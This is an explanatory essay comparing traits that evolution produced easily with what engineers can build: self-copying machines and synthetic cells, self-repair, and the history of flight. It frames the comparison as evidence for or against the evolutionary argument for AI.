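# Capabilities that evolution found easily and engineers still struggle to match

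## What does it mean for something to be easy for evolution and hard for engineers?

Living things do much that engineers would like machines to do. They copy themselves, heal, fly, run over rough ground and make sense of what they see, and a human brain thinks on about 20 watts of power. Engineers have matched some of these abilities, a few only after centuries of trying, but not others. Self-copying is the plainest example of an ability they haven't matched. A bacterium in a drop of nutrient broth takes in simple chemicals, builds every part of a second bacterium from them, copies its own genetic instructions and divides. No factory does this. A car plant makes cars, using presses, steel and computer chips from other firms, and it needs people to run it.

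Contrasts between what evolution produced and what engineers can build particularly interest AI researchers. According to the evolutionary argument for AI, evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers can probably produce it too, before long. Capabilities that evolution produced and engineers cannot yet build count against this argument. How strongly they do so depends on what "easy" and "hard" mean, since each word can refer to several quantities that often differ.

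### Two ways to search for a design

In natural selection, inherited variants that leave more offspring become more common, without foresight or a plan. In directed design, engineers use foresight, theory and tests to build towards a stated goal. Both amount to searching a vast number of possible designs, nearly all of which fail.

Evolution alters organisms that already work. Every intermediate version has to live and breed, so a useful design may be out of reach if its half-finished stages do harm. Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009) gives the human appendix as an example. An infected appendix can kill, and our ancestors would probably have done better without one. But a small appendix is more prone to infection than a large one, so shrinking it gradually would raise the risk of infection before eliminating it. Biologists call this a local optimum, a design that every small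 change makes worse even though some large change would improve it. A surgeon can make the large change by removing the organ. Engineers can escape local optima because an engineer "can think backwards, starting with a goal in mind".

Selection is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a calculation for a mutation that starts in 0.01 per cent of a population. If it raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, it takes about 9,200 generations to reach half the population, or 230,000 years for humans. With a 10 per cent advantage, it takes 92 generations. If the advantage is *s*, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of roughly 1 + *s* each generation, so moving from 1 in 10,000 to one half takes about ln(9,999)/*s*, or 9.2/*s*, generations.

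Some designs lie outside evolution's search altogether, even though their materials are ordinary to an engineer with a furnace. DNA codes for proteins, and proteins work in water with fairly weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy of the reaction that powers most enzymes, so diamond teeth are very unlikely to evolve on Earth. Bacteria can make microscopic metal crystals but have no way to join them into solid metal, which rules out a titanium skeleton.

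### Measuring ease for evolution

Many later writers have used the physicist Brandon Carter's definition of these terms. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he counts a step towards intelligent life as easy if it would happen automatically on a favourable planet, and as hard if it was unlikely in the time available. Nobody can rerun the history of life to see which steps were easy, so biologists have to rely on indirect measures. Three useful ones are how many times a trait arose independently, how long it took to arise once its precursors existed, and whether it appears outside our own line of ancestors.

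If a trait has evolved independently many times, that is good evidence that it was easy for evolution to find, and independent origins are the easiest such evidence to count. This pattern, called convergent evolution, is common among living things. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, estimate that image-forming eyes evolved separately perhaps 40 times. However, the lineages may have inherited a shared head start. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that all animal eyes use opsins, a family of light-sensitive proteins, and that the last common ancestor of animals with eyes already had them. The 40 origins therefore show that eyes evolve easily in lineages that have opsins, but not how hard it was for opsins to evolve.

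A low count is much weaker evidence, because a trait can look unique for reasons unrelated to difficulty. According to Live Science, *Historical contingency and the purported uniqueness of evolutionary innovations* (Vermeij, 2006) compared 23 innovations that biologists had traditionally thought unique, including the genetic code, feathers and human language, with 55 that had arisen repeatedly. Most of the unique ones, with language the exception, are more than half a billion years old, whereas many of the repeated ones are much younger. We would expect this pattern if evidence of other instances had been lost over time.

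Mills and colleagues give three possible explanations for a trait having only one known origin. The trait may have been improbable, perhaps because many factors had to come together, as *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals* suggests for a few great innovations. The first lineage to evolve it may have prevented others from doing so. Or other lineages may have evolved it and died out. Mills and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor took in a photosynthetic bacterium between 90 and 140 million years ago, long after the ancestor of plants and algae had done the same. Biologists know of only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If such a small group had died out a billion years ago, nobody today would know that the event had happened twice.

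The capture of light for energy may be an example of blocking, in which established organisms keep newcomers from competing. It arose just twice, once using chlorophyll and once using a pigment called retinal. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled the energy that each system can extract at different light levels. Chlorophyll systems extracted more below about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight, and retinal systems extracted more above it, so a crude newcomer could not compete at any light level. Blocking would therefore be enough to explain why light capture has only two origins, even if it is fairly easy to evolve, but the model cannot show how often a third system got started.

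If we judge how hard a trait was to evolve by how long it took, it is difficult to decide when to start counting. A trait that needs oxygen in the air cannot appear before the oxygen does. Mills and colleagues argue that complex cells and animals may have taken so long to appear because Earth was not suitable for them earlier, in which case the delays are little evidence of how hard the steps themselves were.

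### The observer selection effect

It matters whether a trait evolved in our own ancestry, because the observer selection effect biases the evidence. Observers can only find themselves where everything needed to produce them happened. Shulman and Bostrom explain this effect with echolocation, the use of sound echoes to locate things, as bats do.

Suppose echolocation appears either on 1 per cent of planets with observers like us or on all of them, and that these two hypotheses are equally likely at first. Earth has echolocating animals. The probability of that observation is 0.01 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds, 1 to 1, by the ratio of these probabilities, which gives odds of 100 to 1 that echolocation appears on all of them, or a probability of about 99 per cent.

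Nervous systems are a different case from echolocation if no observer can exist without one. Whether nervous systems appear on every planet with life or on one in a billion, every observer lives on a planet where they did appear. Observing them therefore has probability 1 under both hypotheses and doesn't change the odds between them. In Shulman and Bostrom's words, innovations that intelligence required "will be observed regardless of their difficulty".

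The echolocation inference shows only that echolocation is easy to evolve given ears, brains and whatever else observers needed along the way. It works only if someone chose echolocation as a test case without first checking which traits Earth's animals have, because a trait chosen because it exists here would be present whether it was easy or hard to evolve. It also requires us to reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some suitable class. Some philosophers add a rule that favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, and under that rule our own existence becomes evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve.

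Repeated origins largely escape the bias, because our existence guarantees that each required trait arose at least once, but not that it arose again in a different lineage. The bias still affects how long each step appears to take. Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The expected times for the locks range from a hundredth of an hour to a hundred hours, and we hear only about the people who succeed. In the successful runs, the three hardest locks each take around a quarter of an hour. A lock with an expected time of a million years would take about as long in such runs. Similarly, we can't tell from duration alone whether a step in human ancestry that took several hundred million years was fairly improbable or extremely improbable.

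### Measuring difficulty for engineers

Engineers leave written records, so their side of the comparison is easier to document. One measure is the number of years from the first serious attempt to the first success. This requires judging which attempts were serious, and, as with evolutionary timing, a delay may reflect the wait for something else. People tried to fly for centuries before anyone had an engine light enough to help. A cruder measure is whether a working version exists. By that standard, engineers have not yet matched self-copying. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on fully automated production, estimates that robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with present physical technology, provided that machines had first taken over all the thinking. The lack of a working machine is also weak evidence of difficulty where few people have tried to build one or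 would pay for it.

The third measure is the engineering gap, the ratio between the best living and the best engineered performance on one named measure. The size of the gap can depend heavily on which measure is chosen. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compares two animals with ten machines. On distance flown per unit of energy, the best animal and the best machine differed by about three orders of magnitude. On distance times mass per unit of energy, they differed by less than one. Counting distance alone favors the lightest fliers, and neither biology nor engineering dictates which measure to use. AI Impacts adds that evolution and engineers were both optimizing for other things as well. An albatross has to do more than fly far, and one of the machines had to be a paramotor because it was competing for a paramotor record.

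### Originating a trait and refining it

How many times a trait has evolved and how far engineers are from matching it are different measures, but arguments about evolution and engineering often confuse them. A trait is easy to originate if it evolves quickly or repeatedly once its precursors exist. A trait is heavily refined if selection has improved it over a very long time, whether or not it was easy to originate. The biology behind this distinction is uncontroversial. According to *Mechanistic constraint and evolutionary history matter for the origin of innovation*, selection can act only on traits that organisms already have, while new features generally come from random mutation.

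Eyes originated easily and have been heavily refined. The ability of some adults to digest milk originated quickly but has had little refinement. Bostrom and Sandberg date the selection for it to the last 5,000 to 10,000 years, and the trait has not yet spread to all human populations. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen has a single known origin and has been refined for more than two billion years. Human language also has a single known origin, but it is recent, so selection has had little time to refine it, however improbable its origin was.

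A large gap between the engineered and evolved versions of an ability is poor evidence that the ability was hard for evolution to originate. Engineers compare their attempts with the product of hundreds of millions of years of improvement, but evolution's first version may have been feeble. The earliest eyes were probably little more than patches of light-sensitive cells, which a cheap electronic sensor easily outperforms. Differences in refinement are also part of one common explanation of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines could do adult-level reasoning tasks before they could match a small child's perception and movement.

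### Four cases

Sorting traits by ease of origination for evolution and by difficulty for engineers gives four cases.

| | Easy for engineers | Hard for engineers |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for evolution** | Forming an image: eyes arose perhaps 40 times, and photography came within a few decades of the first attempts | Powered flight: insects, birds and bats each evolved it, and people took centuries |
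| **Hard for evolution** | A solid metal frame: no organism has one, and metalworkers have made them for millennia | A self-copying system made from non-living matter: one known origin, and no engineered version |

Some of these placements are more certain than others. We can be confident about solid metal because chemistry explains why organisms lack it. Flight belongs in the top right if we measure difficulty by years of trying, but working aircraft exist, and the size of the remaining gap depends on how we score it.

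The bacterium is the doubtful case because its ability to copy itself may not have been easy for evolution. Selection needs something that already copies itself with inherited variation, so it could not have produced the first copier. The origin of life is also among the most popular candidates for a hard step in the lists that Mills and colleagues surveyed, and no observer could exist without it. But life's single known origin is compatible with all three of their readings, so "hard" is a provisional label.

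The evolutionary argument for AI depends on engineers soon being able to match whatever evolution found easy, but the top right cell contains exceptions. It therefore matters which cell general intelligence, the ability to learn and act competently across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, belongs in. If it belongs with flight, or is a mixture of abilities that belong in different cells, then evolution's success with it is a much weaker guide to when engineers will succeed.

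## Why can no machine copy and repair itself as a living cell does?

In the 1940s, before anyone knew the structure of DNA, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in principle how a machine could copy itself. Cells turned out to follow much the same scheme. The main obstacle to building such a machine is practical, because it would have to make all of its own parts, including those of the tools that make them. The same obstacle limits repair, since a machine cannot replace a worn part that it cannot make.

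### Von Neumann's scheme

A machine that builds a copy of itself from a blueprint must give the copy a blueprint too. If the blueprint had to describe itself, it would also have to describe that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use the blueprint twice, once as instructions and once as data to copy.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, set out the four components. A constructor, A, builds any machine whose blueprint it receives. A copier, B, duplicates a blueprint without acting on it. A controller, C, switches the other two on in turn. The last component is the blueprint, f(A + B + C), which describes the constructor, the copier and the controller but not itself. Copying then takes three steps:

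1. The controller starts the copier, which makes a second f(A + B + C).
2. The controller starts the constructor, which follows the blueprint and builds a new A, B and C.
3. The machine attaches the second blueprint to the new A, B and C.

The product, (A + B + C) + f(A + B + C), is identical to the original, so it can repeat the process. The blueprint does not have to describe itself because the copier reproduces it mark by mark without interpreting the marks.

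Von Neumann also considered a blueprint that describes an additional device, D. The machine then builds D as well as a copy of itself, and the copy inherits the instructions for D. Such a machine could be a general-purpose factory. It could also evolve, since an accidental change to the D part of the blueprint would pass to all later generations without disabling the copying machinery. According to Indiana University's *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he thought self-copying alone was trivial, since crystals do it without becoming more complex. He wanted to know how complex a system must be before inherited variation can improve it.

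Biologists later found counterparts of all four components in cells. DNA is the blueprint. Ribosomes, large molecular assemblies that build proteins from RNA transcripts of the DNA, act as the constructor. Enzymes called DNA polymerases act as the copier, duplicating the DNA letter by letter without regard to its meaning. Molecules that switch genes on and off act as the controller. Freitas and Merkle caution that the match is incomplete, because cells contain a good deal that the scheme leaves out.

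Von Neumann's constructor can build any machine that is possible with a given set of parts, which is far more than self-copying requires. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, credits the computer scientist Christopher Langton with showing that a system can copy itself without this general ability. Langton's example was a loop of cells in a simulated grid. Von Neumann's scheme also assumes an unlimited supply of finished parts, so it leaves out the problem engineers have not solved, which is getting a machine to make its own parts.

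### Closure

A self-copying system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and instructions that it can supply itself. With full closure, it takes only raw materials and energy from its surroundings. Much of the engineering literature on closure concerns factories on the Moon or on asteroids, where any missing part has to arrive by rocket. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) traces the idea to a 1980 summer study at NASA's Ames Research Center. The study concluded that self-copying machines were theoretically possible and described the first as a large factory with warehouses and central computing.

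Even a small shortfall in closure requires large imports as copies multiply. A 100-tonne factory that makes 95 per cent of its own mass needs 5 tonnes of parts from elsewhere for each copy. If every factory builds one copy per round, ten rounds turn one factory into 1,024. The 1,023 new ones need 5,115 tonnes of imported parts, about 51 times the mass of the original factory. In general, a factory of mass *m* and closure *c* needs imports of (1 − *c*) × *m* × (2ⁿ − 1) over *n* doublings. With 99 per cent closure, ten doublings need only 1,023 tonnes, but a further ten bring the total to about a million tonnes. Better closure reduces the imports, but they still roughly double with every round, so outside suppliers have to keep doubling their output too.

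According to Hindustan Times' *Scientists take another step towards lab-made life*, one bacterium at the start of the day can become a million by teatime. That takes twenty doublings. A common gut bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* can do this with sugar and a few salts, because it makes all its own proteins, membranes and DNA.

Measuring closure by mass can overstate how much of itself a machine can make. A factory might cast all its own frames and gears but still buy its computer chips, which weigh almost nothing next to steel. To make the chips, it would need a chip plant, and it would also have to make the plant's thousands of specialised components. A system that can start from simple inputs needs more equipment, which it must also copy. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) identifies this trade-off as the basic difficulty.

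One response is to use simpler technology. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations*, a 2023 proposal for turning asteroids into habitats, relies on equipment that robots could make from local material with eighteenth- and nineteenth-century methods. Gears, levers, springs and cams would replace electronics. The robots would still use a few supplies from the original space probe, which engineers in this field call vitamins. The proposal claims 100 per cent closure until the vitamins run out, but closure is incomplete because the robots depend on those supplies. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also finds that closure favours simple designs. Its lunar system would reach full closure in materials only if it also used material from asteroids.

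*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping* suggests starting with a primitive set of machines that cannot copy themselves and having each generation build a more capable one, which is roughly how human industry developed. Industry as a whole, including its workers, is already close to full closure, since it makes the presses, chips and power stations that go into new factories. A single firm has little reason to make everything itself when it can buy parts more cheaply from specialists. Lack of demand therefore partly explains why no self-copying factory exists, but the designers of lunar factories did want closure and have produced only plans.

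### Machines that make parts of machines

The RepRap, a 3D printer meant to print its own components, comes closest of any machine built to the popular idea of a self-copying machine. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), version 1 could print half of its plastic parts but none of its metal parts or electronics. People had to supply the other parts and assemble the printer.

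Another approach is to build everything out of a few standard blocks to keep the list of parts short. *Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) describes a purely mechanical design that uses eight types of block and needs 19 machines: seven sorters, eight recyclers, and one each of a stick-maker, a copier, a decoder and a builder. Most of the machines each fit into a volume of about 120 blocks, which suggests a little over 2,000 blocks for the whole set. The copier and the builder correspond to von Neumann's. The stated aim was to show that the problem is tractable with current technology, but nobody has demonstrated the system physically. Like von Neumann's machine, it also depends on a supply of ready-made parts, because it takes finished blocks as its input.

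*Robot Metabolism* (2024) describes physical robots built from Truss Links, bar-shaped modules that join into frames. The robots can grow by adding links, either loose ones or ones from other machines. In one demonstration, a tetrahedral robot helped a flat arrangement of links fold into a second tetrahedron. But the robots could not make their own links, and a human operator controlled all the physical experiments by keyboard.

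Xenobots, small clusters of living frog cells, come much closer to copying themselves. *Mind the matter* describes a 2021 result from Kriegman and colleagues in which the clusters gathered loose stem cells in a dish into new clusters with a similar form and similar abilities. In *Biological Robots*, Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues explain that they began with living material because it is very hard to get a soft robot made of fluids and rubber to do more than wiggle in place, whereas frog cells already power, move and repair themselves. The team's contribution was largely to find a useful shape by computer simulation. If we count cells as a xenobot's parts, its closure is no better than that of the Truss Links, because frog embryos made the cells.

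Software is the one engineered thing that copies itself easily. A short program, such as a computer virus, can do it. Most work on artificial self-copying has taken place inside computers, according to *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*. But a program that copies itself duplicates only its own description. In von Neumann's terms, the program is the copier, and the computer serves as the constructor and the supply of parts. The program can multiply without adding any computers, which still have to be made in factories.

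### Building a cell

Biologists have tried to make self-copying cells by simplifying living ones and by assembling nonliving parts. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States took the first approach. They worked out which genes a bacterium could do without, made a genome of about 531,000 DNA letters with only the 473 genes that seemed essential, and transplanted it into another bacterium. The resulting cells reproduced. The researchers did not know what almost a third of the genes did, and according to Hindustan Times, 60 or 70 remain unexplained ten years later. *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D* (Thornburg, 2026) reports that JCVI-syn3A, a variant with a few genes added back, completes its cell cycle in 100 minutes.

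This is the smallest known genome that lets a cell grow and divide on its own in a rich broth. But people designed only the genome. The first cell to carry it inherited its membrane, ribosomes and thousands of other working components from its natural parents. The institute's later experiments make this dependence clearer. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) treated bacteria with mitomycin C, a drug that links the DNA strands together so that the cell can never copy them. They then inserted a synthetic genome from a related species, and some of the cells began to grow and divide again.

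The team had to show that the new genomes had entered dead cells and not the few survivors. Without the drug, about 10 billion living cells gave an average of 68 successful transplants, or one for every 150 million cells. With it, only about 7,200 cells could still divide, yet the team got 25 transplants. If only these survivors could accept a genome, one in 288 must have done so, about 500,000 times the rate in untreated cells. Survivors also failed to take up a small ring of DNA that replicates by itself, which they should have done if the drug had made them unusually receptive. In a preprint, Seidel and colleagues conclude that the genomes revived dead cells, and they call the result the first living synthetic bacterial cell built from non-living parts. By "dead", though, they mean unable to replicate. The cells' ribosomes and membranes still worked, and the experiment depended on leaving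 them intact.

SpudCell, which Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and colleagues at the University of Minnesota announced in July 2026, starts from much less. It is a liposome, a hollow sphere of fatty molecules, that the team filled with purified enzymes, ribosomes and seven rings of DNA. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* describes its cycle. The DNA encodes a protein that sits in the membrane and attaches to other liposomes, which the researchers have packed with sugar, lipids, enzymes and ribosomes. When the membranes fuse, the cell grows and gains these supplies. Enzymes copy the DNA, and proteins then crowd onto the outside of the membrane until it bends and splits in two.

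This mechanism avoids the cytoskeleton, the internal scaffolding that natural cells use to divide, which had delayed the field for years. But nothing ensures that each daughter cell gets all seven rings of DNA. After five generations, only about 30 per cent of the cells had the full set, according to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren’t alive*. If the rate of loss was steady, that share fell by about a fifth each generation and would be below 10 per cent after ten.

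SpudCell's ribosomes also deteriorate. The cell has no genes for making them, so the team supplies ribosomes from *E. coli*. After five rounds of division the cells were "limping along a little bit", Engelhart told Scientific American (*Did scientists just create synthetic life?*). He and outside scientists do not yet know whether worn ribosomes, diluted ribosomes or missing DNA is the main cause of the decline. Progress Educational Trust's *synthetic cell feeds grows and divides* reports around ten generations before the system began to lose function, while most other accounts give five. Some of the multi-generation runs also used mechanical splitting, according to The Brighter Side of News' *First-ever synthetic cell grows, divides, replicates and could revolutionize biology*, and the version with genetically encoded division needed linker molecules from outside. The preprint has not yet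 been peer reviewed.

SpudCell's genome has 90,000 letters. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) compares this with an estimated minimum of 113,000 for a living cell, and *Assembly and cell-free expression of a partial genome for the synthetic cell*, a 2025 preprint, puts the likely requirement above 200,000 letters and 150 genes. SpudCell's genome is shorter because its closure is low. It leaves out metabolism and ribosomes, which the researchers provide, so the comparison overstates the cell's efficiency.

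| System | What it copied | What people supplied | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepRap printer, version 1 | Half of its plastic parts | Metal parts, electronics, assembly | Never a whole printer |
| Truss Link robots | Nothing; they grow and help to assemble another robot | Finished links and an operator's commands | One robot helped form a second |
| Xenobots | Clusters of similar form and ability | Loose frog stem cells | New clusters, for as long as there are cells to gather |
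| Minimal bacterium | The whole cell | Rich broth and, at the start, a natural cell to hold the genome | Keeps dividing, every 100 minutes in one variant |
| SpudCell | DNA and some of its proteins | Ribosomes, enzymes, lipids, nutrients | About five generations |

Adamala thinks that ribosomes may be the hardest part of building a cell from the bottom up. A bacterial ribosome contains 54 proteins and three long RNA molecules, and existing ribosomes have to make the proteins. In bacteria, about a third of all ribosomes are making parts for other ribosomes, the biophysicist Jamie Williamson told Science News. SpudCell would have to devote a similar effort to making its own ribosomes before it could do without ones supplied from outside.

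*Autonomous ribosome biogenesis in vitro* (2025), from iSynBio, describes producing ribosomes in a test tube from their genes. The mixture contained native ribosomes to start the process, about 50 other ingredients and an extract of *E. coli* that supposedly includes all of the roughly 100 helper proteins. In June 2026, researchers at RIKEN, a Japanese institute, simplified the last stage, assembling ribosomes from their parts. Since the 1970s, biochemists had needed two steps at different temperatures and magnesium concentrations. Li (2026), in *Dual GTPases Mediate Single-Step In Vitro Reconstruction of E. coli 70S Ribosome*, reports that two helper proteins were enough to do it in one step, in conditions close to those in a cell. Neither group has built a cell that makes its own ribosomes.

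Progress has been slower than the early optimism suggested. *Towards synthesis of a minimal cell* (2006) called a replicating and evolving chemical system that feeds only on small molecules "now conceivable". Twenty years later the best attempt, SpudCell, still needs ribosomes in its food. Much of what it does contain came from evolution, since the team took its proteins from viruses and bacteria, as Science News reports, and has not designed replacements. Hindustan Times says that no part of SpudCell has ancestors, which is fair only if it means the physical molecules in its DNA.

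Even so, directed design does not trail natural selection everywhere in this field. Adamala's team did without a cytoskeleton by adapting a mechanism that no known cell relies on to divide, and the team knows every ingredient it used. The remaining gap is largest in speed and independence. *The industrial explosion* estimates a yearly doubling for robots and factories, and those factories are hypothetical. The minimal bacterium copies itself more than 5,000 times as fast.

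### Repair

Copying and repair depend on each other. DNA polymerase alone gets roughly one letter in 100,000 wrong. At that rate, every copy of the 4.6-million-letter *E. coli* genome would contain about 46 errors, and the lineage would soon accumulate fatal ones. Cells prevent this by proofreading as they copy and correcting mismatches afterwards, which reduces the error rate to about one in a billion, so most copies have no errors. Cells can also repair damage between divisions, because each DNA strand contains the information needed to rebuild the other. Enzymes cut out the damaged stretch and fill the gap by matching letters to the opposite strand.

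Proteins have no such backup, so cells break down worn-out ones and make new ones from the genes. SpudCell has no system for this, though Adamala has listed one for later versions. The developmental biologist Douglas Blackiston told Science News that without quality control, errors in a cell "very, very quickly become catastrophic".

Whole bodies repair themselves the same way, by making new parts to replace old ones. Skin cells migrate and divide until they cover a wound, and a salamander can regrow an entire leg. The immune system also protects the body in a way that materials can't protect themselves, by distinguishing the body's own cells from invaders and killing the invaders and the cells they have infected. Cells keep some of these abilities when researchers take them out of the body. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which Blackiston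 and colleagues cut xenobots about halfway through with a scalpel. Cells moved towards the wound and its edges contracted, closing it within 15 minutes. None of the xenobots died.

Engineers have made materials that heal, but within narrow limits. In 2001 researchers at the University of Illinois mixed tiny capsules of liquid into an epoxy resin. When a crack breaks the capsules, the liquid flows into it and hardens. The material recovered up to 75 per cent of its original toughness, but each capsule works only once, so a second crack in the same place cannot heal. In 2007 another Illinois team supplied the liquid through a network of fine channels instead and healed the same coating up to seven times. Skin heals repeatedly for decades because the body keeps making new cells, whereas the channels only distribute liquid that someone has supplied.

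Self-healing concrete shows the same limit and uses living bacteria to get round it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology embedded dormant bacteria and their food in concrete. When water enters a crack, the bacteria revive and turn the food into limestone. After 100 days in water, the bacterial concrete had sealed cracks up to 0.46 millimetres wide, compared with 0.18 millimetres for ordinary concrete. Sealing cracks keeps water out, which protects the steel inside, but it does little to repair a broken beam. The mix also needs enough food to last as long as the building.

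Robots have done better at adapting to damage than at repairing it. In 2015 a French and American team used a simulation of an undamaged six-legged robot to compute thousands of ways for it to walk. When a leg broke, the robot tried gaits that had been fast in the simulation, measured its actual speed with each one, and revised its estimates for similar gaits. It found a way to walk within about two minutes. The leg remained broken, though, and further failures would leave the robot with fewer working parts. A dog with a broken leg can limp on the other three right away, and the bone heals over several weeks.

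The Truss Link robots fall somewhere between repair and adaptation. After an impact knocked them apart, they could reconnect and recover their shape. This restores the robot if the links are intact, and the robot could replace a failed link with a spare, but it cannot mend the link. *Robot Metabolism* suggests that such robots could sustain themselves "given a continued supply of robot material", which leaves the problem of supplying that material. For now, human technicians with spare parts keep most machines in working order, and they can keep an aircraft flying for decades.

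### Was copying easy for evolution?

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves, so it could not have produced the first one. Chemistry had to do that, helped at most by some weaker precursor of selection. Quanta Magazine reports that the first protocells appeared about 4 billion years ago, early in Earth's history, and that scientists disagree about how they formed. The early date is only weak evidence that this step was likely, because observers may arise only where life began early enough to leave time for them to evolve (an observer selection effect).

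Evidence from laboratory chemistry avoids this bias. If simple molecules that copy themselves turn out to be common, the first step was probably easier than a single origin suggests. Many researchers suspect that early life used RNA, a relative of DNA that can both store information and speed up reactions. RNA molecules that copy other RNA are usually large, which makes them hard to copy and unlikely to form by chance.

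Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) reported a much smaller ribozyme, QT45, in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*. It is 45 letters long and joins ready-made blocks, most of them three letters long. To copy an RNA strand, it first has to make a complementary strand, whose letters pair with those of the original, and then use it as a template to remake the original. QT45 made its own complement from a random mix of blocks, with 94.1 per cent accuracy per letter. According to the preprint, it made itself from 14 chosen blocks, 13 of three letters and one of six. It did the two steps in separate reactions, so it falls short of full self-replication, according to ScienceAlert.

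The accuracy is still low, at 94.1 per cent per letter. If errors are independent, a 45-letter strand comes out perfect only about 6 per cent of the time. SpudCell has the opposite problem. Its copying enzyme is so accurate that it introduces no useful variation, so the researchers had to make variants by hand. A variant with a stronger feeding gene outcompeted the original within five generations, which demonstrates selection, though only among alternatives that people had designed. Adamala told Quanta that she needs a less accurate enzyme, but not one so inaccurate that the genome decays.

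Molecules like QT45 may be fairly common. The team found it by generating vast pools of random RNA and repeatedly selecting the molecules that copied best, according to UKRI's *Scientists’ chemical breakthrough sheds light on origins of life*. There are about 10²⁷ possible sequences of 45 letters, and one molecule of each would weigh around 30 tonnes, so a test tube can hold only a minute fraction of them. Finding a copier in such a small sample suggests that a fair number of sequences can copy RNA, and the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Bridging the gap from chemistry to life* says that RNA copiers are "likely much more abundant than previously anticipated". The inference is not certain, because the rounds of laboratory evolution improved on whatever the first pools contained, and people kept the reactions in mildly alkaline ice and supplied the blocks, which early Earth would have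 had to provide itself.

Szokoli and Hingey (2026) note that the most developed RNA copiers, which join single letters, all descend from one RNA found in a random library. This shared ancestry doesn't mean that such RNAs are rare, because researchers kept improving the first one that worked, and QT45 came from other random pools. Similarly, all life on Earth could share one origin even if successful copiers aren't rare, because the first one may have left no room for others.

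QT45 also narrows the engineering gap if the comparison is with the earliest life instead of a heavily refined modern bacterium. A SpudCell may well be more capable than the protocells of 4 billion years ago. But QT45 was developed in large part through laboratory selection, and SpudCell's enzymes came from organisms, so neither success is due entirely to directed design.

Self-copying is therefore a poor counterexample to the evolutionary argument for AI, since the argument concerns what selection can produce. Cellular repair is a better one, because it evolved once there was already a copier for selection to act on. All known cells can repair their DNA. Some repair may even have been easy to evolve, since a cell that can make its parts already has most of what it needs to replace them. Materials scientists have worked on self-repair for more than two decades without making anything that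 repairs itself as a cell does.

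## Why did human flight take centuries when animals evolved it several times?

Flight is a cleaner test than self-copying because natural selection certainly produced it, more than once, and engineers left a dated record of their own attempts. Engineers were much faster. Vertebrates had lived on land for about 150 million years before any of them flew, whereas the Wright brothers' aeroplane came a little over four centuries after Leonardo da Vinci's sketches of flying machines. For most of those four centuries, inventors had no engine light enough to lift itself. If the lack of an engine explains nearly all of the delay, flight was less difficult for engineers than the length of the delay implies.

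### Four origins

Powered flight, in which an animal stays up by beating its wings, has evolved at least four times. The oldest undisputed fossils of winged insects are about 325 million years old, and genetic comparisons put the origin of wings nearer 400 million years ago. Pterosaurs, a group of extinct reptiles, first appear in the fossil record about 220 million years ago, and birds about 150 million years ago. The oldest bat skeletons, about 52 million years old, already have full wings, so bats must have begun to fly earlier. Some palaeontologists suspect that flight also evolved more than once among small feathered dinosaurs.

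Wing anatomy leaves little doubt that pterosaurs, bats and birds evolved flight separately. A pterosaur's wing was a sheet of skin stretched from one very long finger. A bat's wing is skin stretched across four fingers, and a bird's consists of feathers along an arm whose finger bones have mostly fused. The last common ancestor of the three groups lived more than 300 million years ago and walked on four legs.

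None of these animals is our ancestor, so the observer selection effect does not distort the count. Insects may be an exception, because flying pollinators helped flowering plants spread and our primate ancestors ate the fruit of those plants. Excluding insects leaves three origins of flight.

As with eyes, the lineages started with useful traits in common: pterosaurs, birds and bats all inherited jointed forelimbs, strong muscles, lungs and quick reflexes from ancestors that used them for other things. Flight is therefore easy to evolve for animals that already have these traits. Gliding is easier still. It has evolved dozens of times, including in squirrels, lizards, frogs and snakes, probably because each small increase in a flap of skin makes a jump a little longer.

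### What the inventors lacked

Leonardo, working from the 1480s to about 1505, mostly drew machines that a person would flap with arms and legs. He had no correct theory of lift, and for much of his life he thought a wing stays up by compressing the air beneath it. He also lacked an adequate source of power. In 1680 the Italian physiologist Giovanni Borelli compared the muscles of people and birds and concluded that no one would ever fly by flapping artificial wings.

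The conceptual breakthrough came in 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley separated lift from thrust, which birds get from the same flapping wing. In his design, a fixed wing would hold the machine up and a separate mechanism would push it forward. He measured the lift of inclined surfaces on a rotating arm, published the principles in 1809 and 1810, and built gliders, one of which carried a passenger in 1853. But steam engines were far too heavy for him to use, and his experiments with hot-air and gunpowder engines did not produce a usable one.

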